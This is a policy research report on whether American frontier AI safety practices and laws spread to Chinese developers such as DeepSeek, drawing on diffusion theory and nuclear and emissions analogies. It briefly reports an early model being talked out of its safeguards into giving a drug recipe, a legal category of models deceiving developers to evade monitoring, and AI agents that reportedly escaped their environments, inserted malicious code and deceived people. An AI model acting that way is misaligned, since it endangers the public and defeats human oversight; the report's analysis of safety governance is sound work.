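# Do US Frontier AI Safety Practices Spread to Chinese Developers?

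## What is meant by American safety practice spreading to China?

Frontier models are general-purpose AI models at or near the highest capability of their time, and companies in the United States and China build most of them. Since 2023, the American companies have developed practices to keep these models from causing severe harm. The companies test for dangerous abilities before release, publish rules for how they will respond if the tests find them, and sometimes let outsiders check their work. California has made some of these practices law, and a similar New York law takes effect on 1 January 2027. Few Chinese developers fall under these laws, and none is bound by an American company's commitments. The practices may still spread to China if Chinese companies or regulators choose to adopt them.

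If US safety practices spread to Chinese developers, they protect Americans in two ways. They make American models less likely to help someone build a weapon or to escape their developers' control, and they do the same for Chinese models, which can cause harm far from China. Singer (2025) warned in *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises* that powerful Chinese models without safeguards could threaten American security and economic interests. Many of these models are open-weight, meaning that anyone can download, run and modify their trained parameters.

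A common objection to American safety rules is that they slow American companies while Chinese ones carry on. One reply is that the rules are worth having whatever China does, because an unsafe American model endangers Americans either way. This argument doesn't depend on Chinese developers copying the rules, but copying would strengthen it by making the rules more valuable and putting American companies at less of a disadvantage. Defenders of the rules take a risk, though, if they promise that China will follow. If it doesn't, listeners may reject the sound argument along with the failed forecast.

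Spread also requires influence. Political scientists call it diffusion when one actor's adoption of a practice changes the chance that another adopts it. A Chinese company that tests its model for help with bioweapons may have copied an American one, or its engineers may have seen the danger for themselves, and only copying counts as diffusion. The best-known sign of diffusion, a set of safety commitments that 17 Chinese companies signed in December 2024, could have come about either way.

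### The practices that could spread

Most of the other practices depend on testing for dangerous capabilities, which means measuring how well a model does tasks that would matter in an attack or an accident. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) covers four areas: cybersecurity, persuasion, model autonomy, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. It grades the risk in each from "low" to "critical". A model would reach "high" in the last area if, for example, it enabled someone with an introductory undergraduate biology course to create a biological threat. OpenAI planned to test versions tuned for the misuse in question, since a poor score may only mean that the testers didn't try hard enough to bring out the capability. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2024) found that developers planned such tests during training, before deployment and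 after it.

The law firm WilmerHale, in *Leading Tech Firms Agree to White House’s AI Safeguards* (2023), defined red-teaming as testing for attacks or misuse by simulating them. Developers do this to their own systems in the hope of finding weaknesses before the public does. Unlike a capability test, which measures what a model can do, red-teaming tries to get past the model's safeguards. According to Singer, users could easily persuade an early DeepSeek model to ignore its safeguards, and it reportedly gave one of them a recipe for methamphetamine.

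A threshold is a stated level of capability or risk at which a developer must add safeguards to a model, delay it or withhold it. Under the first policy of Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, a model that could help make biological weapons would require stricter protection against misuse and theft. OpenAI's 2023 rules allowed it to deploy a model only if the risk, with safeguards in place, was "medium" or lower. Thresholds are less precise than they sound. After two and a half years under its policy, Anthropic (2026) reported that some models had clearly approached its thresholds, but that it could not tell whether they had crossed them because the science of evaluation was not good enough.

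A frontier safety policy sets out in writing how a developer will test for severe risks and what it will do at given levels of risk. Publishing the policy lets outsiders hold the company to it and rivals borrow from it. A later edition of METR's comparison lists twelve companies with such policies, including South Korea's Naver and G42 of the United Arab Emirates, but no Chinese company. DeepSeek published a policy summary after that edition, on 3 December 2026.

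Model reports, which developers often call system cards or model cards, accompany a single release. They describe the tests the company ran on that model, the results, the model's limits and its intended uses, while the policy covers what the company will do with any model.

Outside evaluation is useful because companies have reasons to judge themselves leniently. A private group or government institute gets access to the model, ideally before release, and runs its own tests. METR has piloted risk assessments with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon. The main weakness is that evaluators can test only what the company provides.

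In a staged release, a developer gives access first to staff, then to chosen testers, then to the public through a service, and perhaps finally releases the weights. The developer watches for problems at each stage. Nobody can recall weights once they have been downloaded, and the guardrails on a company's servers do not come with them, as Liu (2026) pointed out in *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核* for the Chinese business outlet Yicai. DeepSeek's new policy accordingly requires separate approvals for online service and for open weights, according to ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026).

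Incident reporting is for when the other practices have failed. A developer tells an authority what went wrong so that the authority can respond and warn others. *California SB 53* (2025) lists critical safety incidents, including theft of model weights that leads to death or injury. The list also includes a model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring, if this raises the risk of catastrophe and happens outside a test meant to provoke it.

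### Where the practices came from

On 21 July 2023, seven American companies (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) made eight promises at President Biden's invitation. The White House's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) includes promises to test models internally and externally before release, protect unreleased weights, and report publicly on what models can and cannot do. According to the text reproduced in Digital Watch's *Voluntary commitments from leading artificial intelligence companies*, the promises about particular models covered only those more powerful than any then on the market, and the companies intended the promises to last until regulation took over. The administration wanted the idea to spread abroad and had already consulted twenty other governments, but not China's.

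Written policies came next. Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, the first of its kind according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, and hoped that other companies would copy it in what it called a "race to the top". OpenAI followed on 18 December. Anthropic counts this as a success for its own policy and may be right, but OpenAI credits "Responsible Scaling Policies" in general in its document and links to METR's post on the idea, not to Anthropic's policy. It is hard to tell who copied whom even between two companies in San Francisco, and it will be harder between American and Chinese developers.

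The practices are not purely American, either. The UK and South Korean governments convened the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, where sixteen companies made commitments that this report calls the Seoul pledges. Their text, the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), opens with a list that matches the White House promises almost item for item, then adds thresholds and published safety policies. The signatories included companies from Canada, France, South Korea, the United Arab Emirates and China, the last represented by Zhipu. A Chinese company that follows the Seoul pledges is therefore following an American practice indirectly, in a form that the British and South Korean governments helped shape.

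Laws came last. Governor Gavin Newsom signed California's SB 53 on 29 September 2025. In *California law mandates increased developer transparency for large AI models* (2025), DLA Piper expected it to be the country's broadest public transparency law for AI developers. New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the RAISE Act that December and, on 27 March 2026, signed amendments that brought it into line with California's law, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026).

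Both laws cover models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, and put the heaviest duties on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Those companies must write, publish and obey a safety policy that covers thresholds, safeguards, outside assessment and the security of unreleased weights. They must publish a report with each new frontier model, and regularly send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from models they use internally. The main differences, going by the Californian text and the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), are these:

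| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|
| In effect from | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 |
| Deadline for incident reports | 15 days | 72 hours |
| Who receives them | Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
| Registration | None | Disclosure statement naming the main owners, renewed every two years |
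| Whistleblower protection | Yes | None in the act |

Both laws let each company set its own safety thresholds, and the state can fine a company for breaking its own rules. California's legislators acknowledged that the major developers had already made publishing their policies an industry practice, and the law made it mandatory. In a signing statement quoted in the Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*, Newsom presented California's law as a blueprint for other states and spoke of shaping AI policy "beyond our borders".

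Neither law exempts foreign companies. A Chinese developer with enough revenue and a large enough model could come under New York's act by deploying that model in the state, but it would then be complying with a legal requirement rather than following the American example.

### The Chinese actors

The most important developers are DeepSeek, Alibaba, Tencent, Baidu, Zhipu, Moonshot and MiniMax. Some are large internet companies with many other businesses, while others are young companies that do little besides building models. They deal with two main centres of authority.

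The first is the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology, which both promotes and oversees the industry. It has a think tank, the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), and guides the AI Industry Alliance, a consortium of companies. The alliance is so close to CAICT that *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* (Elmgren, Singer and Guest, 2025) calls it a part of CAICT. The alliance organised the December 2024 commitments, so signing them also pleased the ministry. The alliance's pledges can foreshadow regulation. Singer traces China's rules on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes to alliance recommendations and a joint pledge of 2019 and 2020.

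The second is the Cyberspace Administration of China, which controls online content and has led the writing of binding rules for algorithms and generative AI. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) describes its role in AI as marginal in the years after the 2017 national AI plan, when the science ministry led. The standards committee TC260 works under the Cyberspace Administration's guidance and turns broad rules into technical requirements that companies can check themselves against.

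The remaining participants are researchers. Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed institute, builds and tests models. In July 2025 it published a risk management framework for frontier models with Concordia AI, a Beijing organisation that specialises in AI safety. DeepSeek's December 2026 policy refers to the second version of that framework, and Concordia AI has done external testing of a DeepSeek model, so the two organisations now have some influence over a leading company.

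The China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA) links several of these bodies. Established in February 2025, it is China's counterpart to other countries' AI safety institutes, but it is a network rather than an agency. Tsinghua University is its hub, and its members include CAICT and Shanghai AI Laboratory. When Elmgren and colleagues examined it in October 2025, it had no dedicated staff or budget of its own, and it mainly represented China abroad. Foreign safety institutes can therefore deal with it as a counterpart, but it is probably the wrong body to approach about changing a Chinese developer's release plans.

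### Words, policies, conduct and law

Four different things could cross from the United States to China, and evidence for one is weak evidence for the others.

Written promises are the easiest part of safety practice to adopt, because a company can sign one quickly and general wording commits it to little that anyone could check. The White House promises, the Seoul pledges and the Chinese commitments are all of this kind. Their texts are public and dated, which also makes them the easiest place to look for copying.

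A written policy takes more work, because someone inside the company has to choose the risks, set the thresholds and name the people who can stop a release. DeepSeek's policy, for instance, sets up an ethics committee of at least seven members, which must approve the release of weights for its more capable models. Outsiders can check the company's actions against a policy that specific.

The protection comes from what a company does, such as the tests it runs and the models it holds back. What companies do can lag far behind what they say, in China and elsewhere. At the Bletchley summit in November 2023, four major developers agreed to open their models to testing before release. By late April 2024, three of them had yet to give Britain's AI Safety Institute the access they had promised, according to a Politico report cited in Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary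 safety commitments*. Liu raises the same doubt about the safety rules companies write for themselves, which may not hold when safety conflicts with commercial interest.

Laws can make conduct compulsory, even for companies that never signed a pledge. They can also come at different stages in different countries. In the United States, companies first made promises and then adopted policies, and statutes later required them to maintain such policies. In China, regulators can draw directly on an alliance pledge, as they did with deepfakes, without companies first publishing policies of their own.

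## By what routes could an American practice reach a Chinese developer?

An American safety practice could reach a Chinese developer directly, when the developer's staff read what a rival has published, or indirectly, through customers, foreign laws, Chinese research institutes or a ministry. The route affects how much of the practice the developer follows. A company that adopts a test because it finds problems has reason to run it properly, while a company that signs a pledge to look respectable can sign it and do nothing more.

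### Theories of diffusion

The sociologists DiMaggio and Powell argued in *The iron cage revisited* (2000, reprinted from a 1983 article) that organisations in the same field grow more alike even as each tries to change for its own reasons. They described three processes. Coercive pressure comes from the state and from others on whom an organisation depends. Mimetic copying happens when an organisation is unsure what to do and follows others. Normative pressure comes from professions, whose members carry shared standards from one employer to the next. Mimetic copying is likely in frontier AI safety, because nobody yet knows which tests are good enough.

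Political scientists applied similar ideas to governments. Simmons, Dobbin and Garrett (2006), in *The International Diffusion of Liberalism*, asked why so many countries took up free markets and democracy in the late twentieth century. They distinguished four mechanisms by which one government's choices affect another's:

- Coercion: a powerful country changes a weaker one's incentives, for example by attaching conditions to loans.
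- Competition: a government follows a rival for fear of losing investment or export sales.
- Learning: evidence from elsewhere changes beliefs about what works.
- Emulation: a government adopts what experts or respected peers consider proper, though it cannot tell whether the policy works.

Shipan and Volden (2008), in *The Mechanisms of Policy Diffusion*, tried to separate these mechanisms with data on antismoking laws in the 675 largest American cities between 1975 and 2000. They measured learning by the share of a state's population that already lived under such a law, and imitation by whether the nearest bigger city had one. For competition, they compared a city's population with that of nearby cities without the law, where smokers might go to eat instead. For coercion, they looked at state laws that regulated the same things or barred local rules. All four mechanisms had an effect, but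 the effect of imitation faded sooner than the others. Larger cities learned more from other cities and imitated them less.

They distinguish learning, which is about the action, from imitation, which is about the actor. Someone who avoids a hot stove after seeing another person burnt by it is learning, while a child who jumps off the garage roof because an older brother did is imitating.

This literature often uses "emulation" only for copying to gain standing, which Shipan and Volden call imitation. From here on, it means following someone's example without an agreement or compulsion, whether to learn or to gain standing. Haunschild (1996), in *Modes of Interorganizational Imitation*, offers a way to tell these motives apart: organisations may copy what is common, what a certain kind of organisation does, or what seems to have worked for others. A Chinese developer is probably learning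 if it adopts a test only after the test has caught a dangerous model, and probably seeking standing if it adopts whatever OpenAI does, useful or not.

### Learning from policies, tests and incidents

Learning takes several steps. An American company publishes a safety policy, a test result or an account of something that went wrong. Someone at a Chinese developer reads it, judges that it applies to their company's models, adapts the practice and persuades managers to pay for it.

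Chinese developers can easily read about American practices. In the article that reported DeepSeek's policy, Liu also told Chinese readers that OpenAI had paused training of internal models to meet its safety standards, and that Anthropic had postponed the first stage of training its next model from November to January. OpenAI had made its announcement about two weeks earlier.

Judging whether a practice works is much harder. Simmons and colleagues expect learning to follow visible success, but when no disaster follows a safety policy, observers can't easily tell whether the policy prevented one. Shipan and Volden say that when success is hard to measure, policymakers may take wide adoption without later repeal as a sign of it. A Chinese developer could likewise reason that thresholds must be workable because a dozen companies have them, without knowing whether they prevent harm. This kind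 of learning can spread mistakes. Simmons and colleagues point out that new evidence does not guarantee true beliefs, and that people who watch a few leaders and ignore what they know themselves can end up following the herd.

Test methods should spread more easily than policies, because an engineer can run a published test and see the result. Elmgren and colleagues reported that Shanghai AI Laboratory used Inspect, evaluation software from Britain's AI safety institute, to assess frontier risks in 2025. They also cited Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, who thought the laboratory's work had moved closer to American and British evaluations in both the risks it studied and its methods. This is fairly good evidence that the laboratory learned from foreign practice, but its use of Inspect can be credited to American law or policy only to the extent that the British institute drew on American practice.

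Chinese developers may learn faster from incidents than from policies because failure is easier to see than success. But they can learn from an incident without ever having read an American policy, so this learning is hard to use as evidence of American influence.

### Standing and customers

A developer may want foreign customers, investors and researchers to regard it as a serious company. If they come to expect serious companies to publish a safety policy, the easiest response is to adopt only the visible part of the practice. Simmons and colleagues describe countries that signed human rights treaties even as Amnesty International criticised them for abuses. They also cite research finding that many countries ratified international labour treaties guaranteeing welfare rights, but that ratification led to higher welfare spending only in developed countries. The others lacked the money,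 so Simmons and colleagues do not think their failure to raise spending necessarily showed bad faith.

A young Chinese company could promise to test for biological risks before it has anyone who can run the tests. The sociologists Meyer and Rowan argued that organisations shaped by outside expectations keep a gap between their formal structure and their daily work. Companies that adopt a safety practice to gain standing are therefore likely to adopt it quickly and publicly but to change their conduct more slowly.

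The wish for standing has limited influence, however. The organisers of the Seoul pledges approached Chinese companies before the summit, according to Singer, but only Zhipu signed. Singer does not think the others necessarily lacked interest, but a foreign invitation was not enough to get them to sign.

Customers could put more pressure on Chinese developers than conference audiences could. Hodge (2026), in *Fears grow over companies’ use of cheaper, potentially dangerous Chinese AI*, reported that regulators worry about businesses taking on significant risk by adopting Chinese AI tools, sometimes unwittingly through open-source software. A bank with the same worry could ask a Chinese supplier for test results. The supplier might then publish a model report like those of its American competitors, and other suppliers would have to match it.

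So far, price seems to matter more to many buyers. 虎嗅网's *欧盟的“有条件需要”* (2026), an article on a Chinese technology site, reports that Lindy cut the cost of running its AI by about 95% when it moved from Anthropic's Claude to DeepSeek-V4, and that Floxy, an Estonian company, saved about 92% with an earlier DeepSeek model. It also cites a wish for independence from American suppliers, especially after US export controls briefly took an Anthropic model offline worldwide in June 2026. Customers with such strong reasons to switch may not insist on much safety evidence. Those who run downloaded weights on their own computers may not be paying the developer at all, which gives them little to bargain with.

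Competition can also work against safety. Shipan and Volden expected cities to avoid smoking bans if they feared losing diners to neighbouring cities. Similarly, a developer that delays a model for testing can lose customers to one that does not. Simmons and colleagues add that competitive pressure comes mainly from close rivals, not from the most powerful player. If that holds for AI, Alibaba will respond more to DeepSeek's safety practice than to Anthropic's, and the spread of a practice among Chinese developers will depend heavily on whether a leading one adopts it first.

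### Foreign law as a condition of market access

The legal scholar Anu Bradford coined the term "Brussels effect" for the spread of European Union rules beyond the EU's borders. *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence* (Siegmann and Anderljung, 2022) applied the idea to the EU's AI Act while it was still a draft. It distinguished a *de facto* effect, in which companies sell EU-compliant products elsewhere because that is more profitable than making two versions, from a *de jure* effect, in which other governments write similar laws.

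Five conditions make the *de facto* effect more likely:

- The market is large, and multinational companies serve it.
- The rules are stricter than those elsewhere.
- The regulator is competent enough to write and enforce them well.
- Customers keep buying even if compliance raises the price or lowers the quality.
- Making separate versions is expensive.

The last condition matters most for safety practice in China. A developer can put a label or a content filter on its European service and leave it off at home, and Siegmann and Anderljung observe that companies often already make products specifically for the Chinese market. But a test for dangerous capabilities examines the underlying model, so a result obtained for Europe also holds for the same model in China. Open-weight models are even harder to split by market, since users in Paris and Shanghai download the same file. European law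 is therefore more likely to change how a Chinese developer tests its models in China than how it filters their answers there.

Siegmann and Anderljung described four channels for the *de jure* effect. A government may copy the EU's law because it thinks the law is good. The EU may promote the law in international bodies. A similar law at home may be less burdensome because companies already comply with the EU's. The EU may also tie adoption to trade. They thought the effect was more likely in China than in the United States because China had already adopted many EU-inspired laws. They did not expect China to copy protections for individuals against the state's own use of AI.

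They also thought a "Washington effect" unlikely, since American law would probably not be stricter than European law. A Chinese developer that changes its practice to keep foreign customers may well be complying with EU law. In that case, the United States can claim credit only for what the EU borrowed from American companies.

Evidence of a Brussels effect in AI is still thin. Hajdari (2026), in *How the EU AI Act is reshaping company rules*, reported on data from 2,973 companies worldwide. Only 13% had a formal AI governance framework, and 53% of those cited the Act in their governance disclosures. Of the companies that cited it, 47% have their headquarters outside the EU. These figures imply about 96 non-EU companies, or 3% of the total, and some of them must obey the Act anyway because they sell in Europe. *Is there still a Brussels effect for artificial intelligence* (2025) describes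 the effect as less apparent than it was for e-commerce and social media. Siegmann and Anderljung most expected to see it in high-risk products, but it has not yet been tested there because the EU has postponed the rules for those products to December 2027 and August 2028 (European Commission, *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*).

#### Which laws reach Chinese developers

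The AI Act applies to Chinese developers that make a general-purpose model available in the EU, because it covers providers wherever they are based, as the trade site Techstrong.ai explained in *EU begins enforcing AI Act*. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission's AI Office has been able to investigate providers, require technical evaluations, fine them and restrict their access to the market.

The heaviest duties apply to models with "systemic risk". A model qualifies if it has "high-impact capabilities" or if the Commission designates it, according to Quinn Emanuel's *EU AI Act obligations on general purpose AI model providers*. The Act as passed presumes such capabilities in any model trained with more than 10^25 computing operations and sets no minimum revenue. The law firm Pinsent Masons reported that DeepSeek's rise in early 2025 led European policymakers to consider changing the compute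 measure. Open release does not exempt these models from the duties, as 虎嗅网 warned its Chinese readers.

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act probably reach fewer Chinese developers than European law does, because their threshold of 10^26 operations is ten times higher. The revenue threshold matters less, and it will not exclude Alibaba, Tencent or Baidu, because California's law counts affiliates' revenue.

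A rough calculation shows how far apart the limits are. Training takes about six operations for each parameter in use and each token, or fragment of text, in the training data. A model that uses 50 billion parameters at a time and trains on 30 trillion tokens needs

6 × (5 × 10^10) × (3 × 10^13) = 9 × 10^24 operations.

That is just below the European limit and less than a tenth of the American one. A model's total parameter count is not enough to determine whether it exceeds either limit, because many models use only a fraction of their parameters for each token. The Next Web reports that Moonshot's Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, but calculating its training compute also requires knowing how many it uses for each token and how much data it was trained on.

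A law that applies to a Chinese developer may still not be enforced against it. The Next Web noted that open weights make the AI Act harder to enforce, and Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*, reported criticism of the pace and resourcing of the Commission's work. California and New York could struggle to collect a fine from a company with no staff or assets in the United States.

Chinese developers have not hurried to show that they comply with the Act. About 190 organisations, including Anthropic and OpenAI, signed the EU's voluntary code on labelling AI-generated content, but the only Chinese company 虎嗅网 found among them was Lenovo, the computer maker. This is weak evidence about severe risks, which the code does not cover, and a company can comply with the Act without signing the code. 虎嗅网 also suggests that Chinese developers may hold back because committing to the European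 market could bring them into conflict with Chinese limits on sending frontier model weights abroad.

DeepSeek's policy nevertheless shows a hint of European influence. Its title uses the AI Act's term, "systemic risk", rather than "catastrophic risk", the term in California's law. Three of its four risk areas (cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and loss of control) also appear among the EU duties listed in Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026).

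### Chinese intermediaries and ministries

Few Chinese developers need to read foreign policies and laws in the original, because research institutes, consultants and lawyers select what seems useful, translate it, adapt it to Chinese law and offer it to companies.

Consultants do this openly for European law. EY's *AI ACT生效* (2026) advises Chinese exporters to turn each clause of the AI Act into tasks and assign each task to a department, with a written reason. EY's software platform generates a list of a company's duties from a questionnaire and checks the evidence the company uploads. Lawyers give similar advice. In Yicai Global's *Compliance, Not Tech, Is First Hurdle for Chinese AI Firms Going Global* (2026), Gu Zhaoqin of Duan & Duan Law Firm urged companies to build compliance into their products from the start. Such professional advice is an example of what DiMaggio and Powell call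 normative pressure. Many companies can copy the same phrases from one consultant's template into their policies without their staff ever comparing them with the foreign original.

Research institutes rewrite more of what they pass on. According to Singer, China often prepares to join an international effort by launching a domestic one in "Party-speak", because an idea lasts longer in Chinese policy if people can trace it to Chinese roots. In 2023, for example, China launched its own Global AI Governance Initiative two weeks before it signed the Bletchley Declaration, the statement on AI risk from the first international AI safety summit. An institute that works this way has good reason to leave out its American sources, so a missing citation is only weak evidence against copying. Chinese institutes may also improve what they borrow or add ideas of their own. Elmgren and colleagues describe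 the result as the "organic diffusion" of good practice through local institutions.

Ministry officials may learn of a foreign practice themselves, or through an institute that works for them, and then press companies to adopt it. The officials may be acting on what they have learned or out of a wish for standing, but the companies are being coerced by their own government. The government can back this pressure with penalties. *China's CAC Moves to Active AI Enforcement in 2026* (Mills, 2026) reports that the Cyberspace Administration penalised apps including Jianying and Jimeng AI in 2026 for breaking labelling rules.

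A practice that spreads through national rules could change many companies at once, including those with no interest in safety or foreign markets. Counting company policies could miss this spread, because Chinese developers may see little point in publishing a policy on a subject that national rules already cover. Shipan and Volden similarly expected cities to pass fewer smoking laws of their own once their state had acted.

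### A common cause or independent invention

Practices can also become similar without one developer influencing another, which is why the political scientist Gilardi (2016) distinguishes convergence from diffusion. Simmons and colleagues assume that governments decide independently unless the evidence is strong enough to show otherwise. The same starting assumption is useful for studying companies.

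Developers in both countries may also adopt the same practice because of a common cause, without one influencing the other. If models in both countries become able to help with cyberattacks, developers in both may start testing for that ability. An incident can also prompt developers to change their practices. According to Uuk, AI agents escaped their environments, inserted malicious code and deceived people in the summer of 2026. Any developer that heard about this could have tightened its rules in response.

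A common cause can produce the same sequence as copying. If Chinese developers reach a dangerous capability some months after American ones, they will also write rules for it some months later, whether or not they have read the American rules. The order of adoption is therefore poor evidence of copying on its own.

The other rival explanation is that the Chinese developer came up with the practice independently. Some problems have only a few sensible solutions, and competent engineers will find them. Anyone who releases open weights can see that the model needs testing without the company's guardrails, so DeepSeek could have arrived at its rule requiring this on its own. Shared details with no obvious reason behind them are stronger evidence that a practice spread. Two companies may both decide to test for biological risks, but they are unlikely to choose the same unusual threshold by chance.

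Shipan and Volden could use statistics to separate influence from similar circumstances because they had data on hundreds of cities over 25 years. China has only a handful of leading developers, so the evidence has to come from the details of each case.

### Tests for telling the explanations apart

The table lists what each explanation predicts. These predictions are inferences from the theories and from how the routes work, and real cases will often mix several of them.

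| Explanation | Timing | Shared wording | Citations | Who drafts | Clauses dropped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learning | After results or incidents become public, possibly years later | Technical terms, test designs, numbers | Research papers, model reports | Safety engineers | Those that seem useless or do not fit the company's models |
| Standing | Soon after a leader acts, often near a summit | Broad principles | Famous foreign pledges | Policy or publicity staff | Costly or checkable ones |
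| Buyers' demands | After customers ask or a close rival moves | Terms from contracts and questionnaires | Certificates, industry standards | Sales and compliance staff | Those no buyer asks about |
| Foreign law | Near a legal deadline | Terms from the statute | The law or its official code | Lawyers | Those beyond the legal minimum |
| Chinese intermediary | After an institute or consultant publishes a version | The intermediary's Chinese phrases, across several companies | The intermediary, seldom the foreign source | Researchers or consultants | Politically awkward ones |
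| Chinese ministry | Many companies at once, after an official signal | Nearly identical texts | Chinese laws and official documents | Officials or bodies they guide | Limits on the state |
| Common cause | After the same event or capability appears in each country | Little beyond the name of the problem | The event or research on it | Each company for itself | No pattern |
| Independent invention | No link to American dates | Only obvious terms | The company's own work | Company staff | No pattern |

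An invented case shows how to use these tests. Suppose that in March an American developer publishes a new rule for biological risk. The company will ask two groups of novices to plan a laboratory task, one using its model and the other using only the internet. If the group with the model succeeds at least 1.7 times as often, the company will delay the release. It also promises to publish the results and let an outside evaluator check them. In May, newspapers worldwide report that someone used an AI model to try to make a toxin. In July, a Shanghai institute publishes a testing guide. In October, a Chinese developer adopts a policy with the same experiment and the same figure of 1.7, but without publication or outside checks. The company's engineers wrote the policy, which cites the Shanghai guide.

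Learning through the institute best explains the text. The timing fits learning, transmission by the institute or a common response to the toxin case. The figure of 1.7 is much stronger evidence. If copying and separate work seemed equally likely at first, and copying makes such a match 20 times as likely, the odds of copying are 20 to 1. If the figure also appears in the July guide, the institute probably passed it on. No other Chinese company has published a similar text, which is evidence against a ministry's involvement. The company left out the clauses that would let outsiders check it, as one would expect if it wanted standing. But a company interested only in standing would probably have dropped the number too, and would have left the drafting to its publicity staff.

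The American rule may not be the best explanation of the company's decision to have a policy. The toxin case might have led the company to adopt some such test anyway, and the American rule might only have saved its engineers the trouble of designing one. Attributable adoption measures this influence. It is the probability that the developer adopts the practice if the Americans do, minus the probability that it would have done so anyway. If those probabilities were 75% and 60%, the American rule added only 15 percentage points, even though the Chinese engineers plainly copied it. To estimate the second probability, a researcher would need to know whether the company had begun a draft, hired testers or run a similar experiment before March.

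## What have earlier cases of safety practice crossing between rival states shown?

The United States has helped rivals handle dangerous technology safely before, and China has often copied foreign safety rules that no treaty required. The best-documented cases involve nuclear weapons, nuclear power, cars and laboratories. Some are old enough to show whether the copied practices changed what people did.

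### Nuclear weapons and nuclear power

A permissive action link is a lock on a nuclear weapon that stops anyone from arming or launching it without a code. The earliest were little more than locks on the firing system. Later ones encrypt information the weapon needs to detonate, and some make the weapon unusable if a thief tampers with it. The United States began fitting them in the early 1960s, partly because it kept weapons in allied countries.

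An unauthorised Soviet launch would have killed Americans, so the United States had reason to want Soviet weapons locked too. In December 1962 John McNaughton, a senior Pentagon official, described the American locks in a public speech in Ann Arbor, Michigan, partly so that Soviet officials would hear about them. He disclosed the purpose and the general idea but no designs. Soviet engineers later built their own locks. The Soviet government kept its arrangements secret, so outsiders cannot say how long that took or how much the speech influenced them. The Soviet government also had its own reasons to stop commanders from firing without permission.

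In the 1990s China sought American help with locks that prevent unauthorized use of nuclear weapons, and Washington declined. *Keep Your Enemies Safer* (2024), by Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, compares American nuclear safety cooperation with the Soviet Union, Russia and China, and offers an explanation for why it differed. Engineers can copy a simple safety device from a general description, but they have to work through the details of a complex one together, which risks exposing each side's sensitive information. According to *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), Ding concludes that sharing complex technologies takes close technical cooperation and a high degree of trust.

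By the 1990s, warhead locks were so complex that an American engineer could hardly have taught a Chinese engineer to build one into a warhead without discussing how warheads work. Trust was also declining, and contacts between the two countries' weapons laboratories ended late in the decade amid American allegations of Chinese espionage.

Those contacts had taken a long time to build. Hecker (2026), in *A Personal Perspective of U.S.-China Nuclear Science and Security Cooperation*, traces one of them to 1964, when the American Ray Nix and the Chinese Yang Fujia were young physicists in the same research group in Copenhagen. Nix went to work at Los Alamos, the American weapons laboratory, and Yang visited it with a Chinese delegation in 1978. Yang later arranged for Harold Agnew, by then the laboratory's former director, to become the first Westerner to see China's nuclear test site. RAND's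 *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) concludes that a record of contact between experts can be critical to later cooperation.

Formal cooperation achieved much more in civilian nuclear power. The United States and China signed a science and technology agreement in January 1979, and that April a Chinese delegation attended briefings at Los Alamos on reactor safety and on safeguards for nuclear materials. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which licenses American reactors, promoted cooperation on safety and regulation. Hecker credits collaboration with the United States for China's modern system of nuclear regulation, and says that China also improved the security of its nuclear materials. He took part in much of this history and favours cooperation, so his account is informed, but it does not establish what China would have done without American help. China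 could also learn from others, since it joined the International Atomic Energy Agency in 1984 and bought reactors from France.

Civil aviation may be a similar success, but it is weaker evidence of influence than reactor regulation. Ding told Schmidt Sciences, a research funder, that China has a "remarkable safety record" in both aviation and nuclear power, and often leads the world on measures of safety. A low accident rate doesn't show where a country's safety practices came from, and foreign regulators, aircraft makers and China's own officials could all have contributed to those in aviation.

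### Vehicle emission limits

China copied Europe's limits on car exhaust without needing an agreement with anyone. Saikawa (2013), in *Policy Diffusion of Emission Standards*, counted 67 countries, 36 of them developing, that had adopted comprehensive limits by 2009 without any international requirement. Each used American, Japanese or European standards.

In 1970 the United States proposed to cut car exhaust emissions by 90%, though it put off the full requirement until 1983. Japan, which exported cars to the United States, tightened its own rules soon afterwards and had them in effect by 1978. Germany and Britain, also large exporters, wanted Europe to adopt the American limits, but France, which sold few cars in America, vetoed this. Europe then wrote its own, more moderate limits. China adopted these in 2000, about eight years after Europe introduced them.

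The Chinese limits came from Europe, but researchers disagree about why China wanted them. Saikawa interviewed 41 managers, researchers, officials and professors in China in 2008 and 2009. They said car companies that already had the cleaner technology lobbied for the European limits, over strong opposition from domestic companies that lacked it. In this account, the pressure came from export markets, because a company that has fitted catalytic converters to sell cars abroad does not want cheaper, dirtier cars to undercut it at home.

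Saikawa and Urpelainen, in *Environmental Standards as a Strategy of International Technology Transfer*, pointed out that this account has difficulty explaining why China adopted the limits when its own carmakers could not yet compete in international markets. They proposed that developing countries with a promising car market use emission rules to make foreign manufacturers supply newer technology. Their statistics support this, since countries with more foreign investment in car making were more likely to adopt the limits. Both accounts could be true, because the companies that lobbied could have wanted protection from cheap rivals while the government wanted their technology. If the government's motive mattered more, though, the case is less encouraging for AI, because a safety rule would not obviously bring China new technology.

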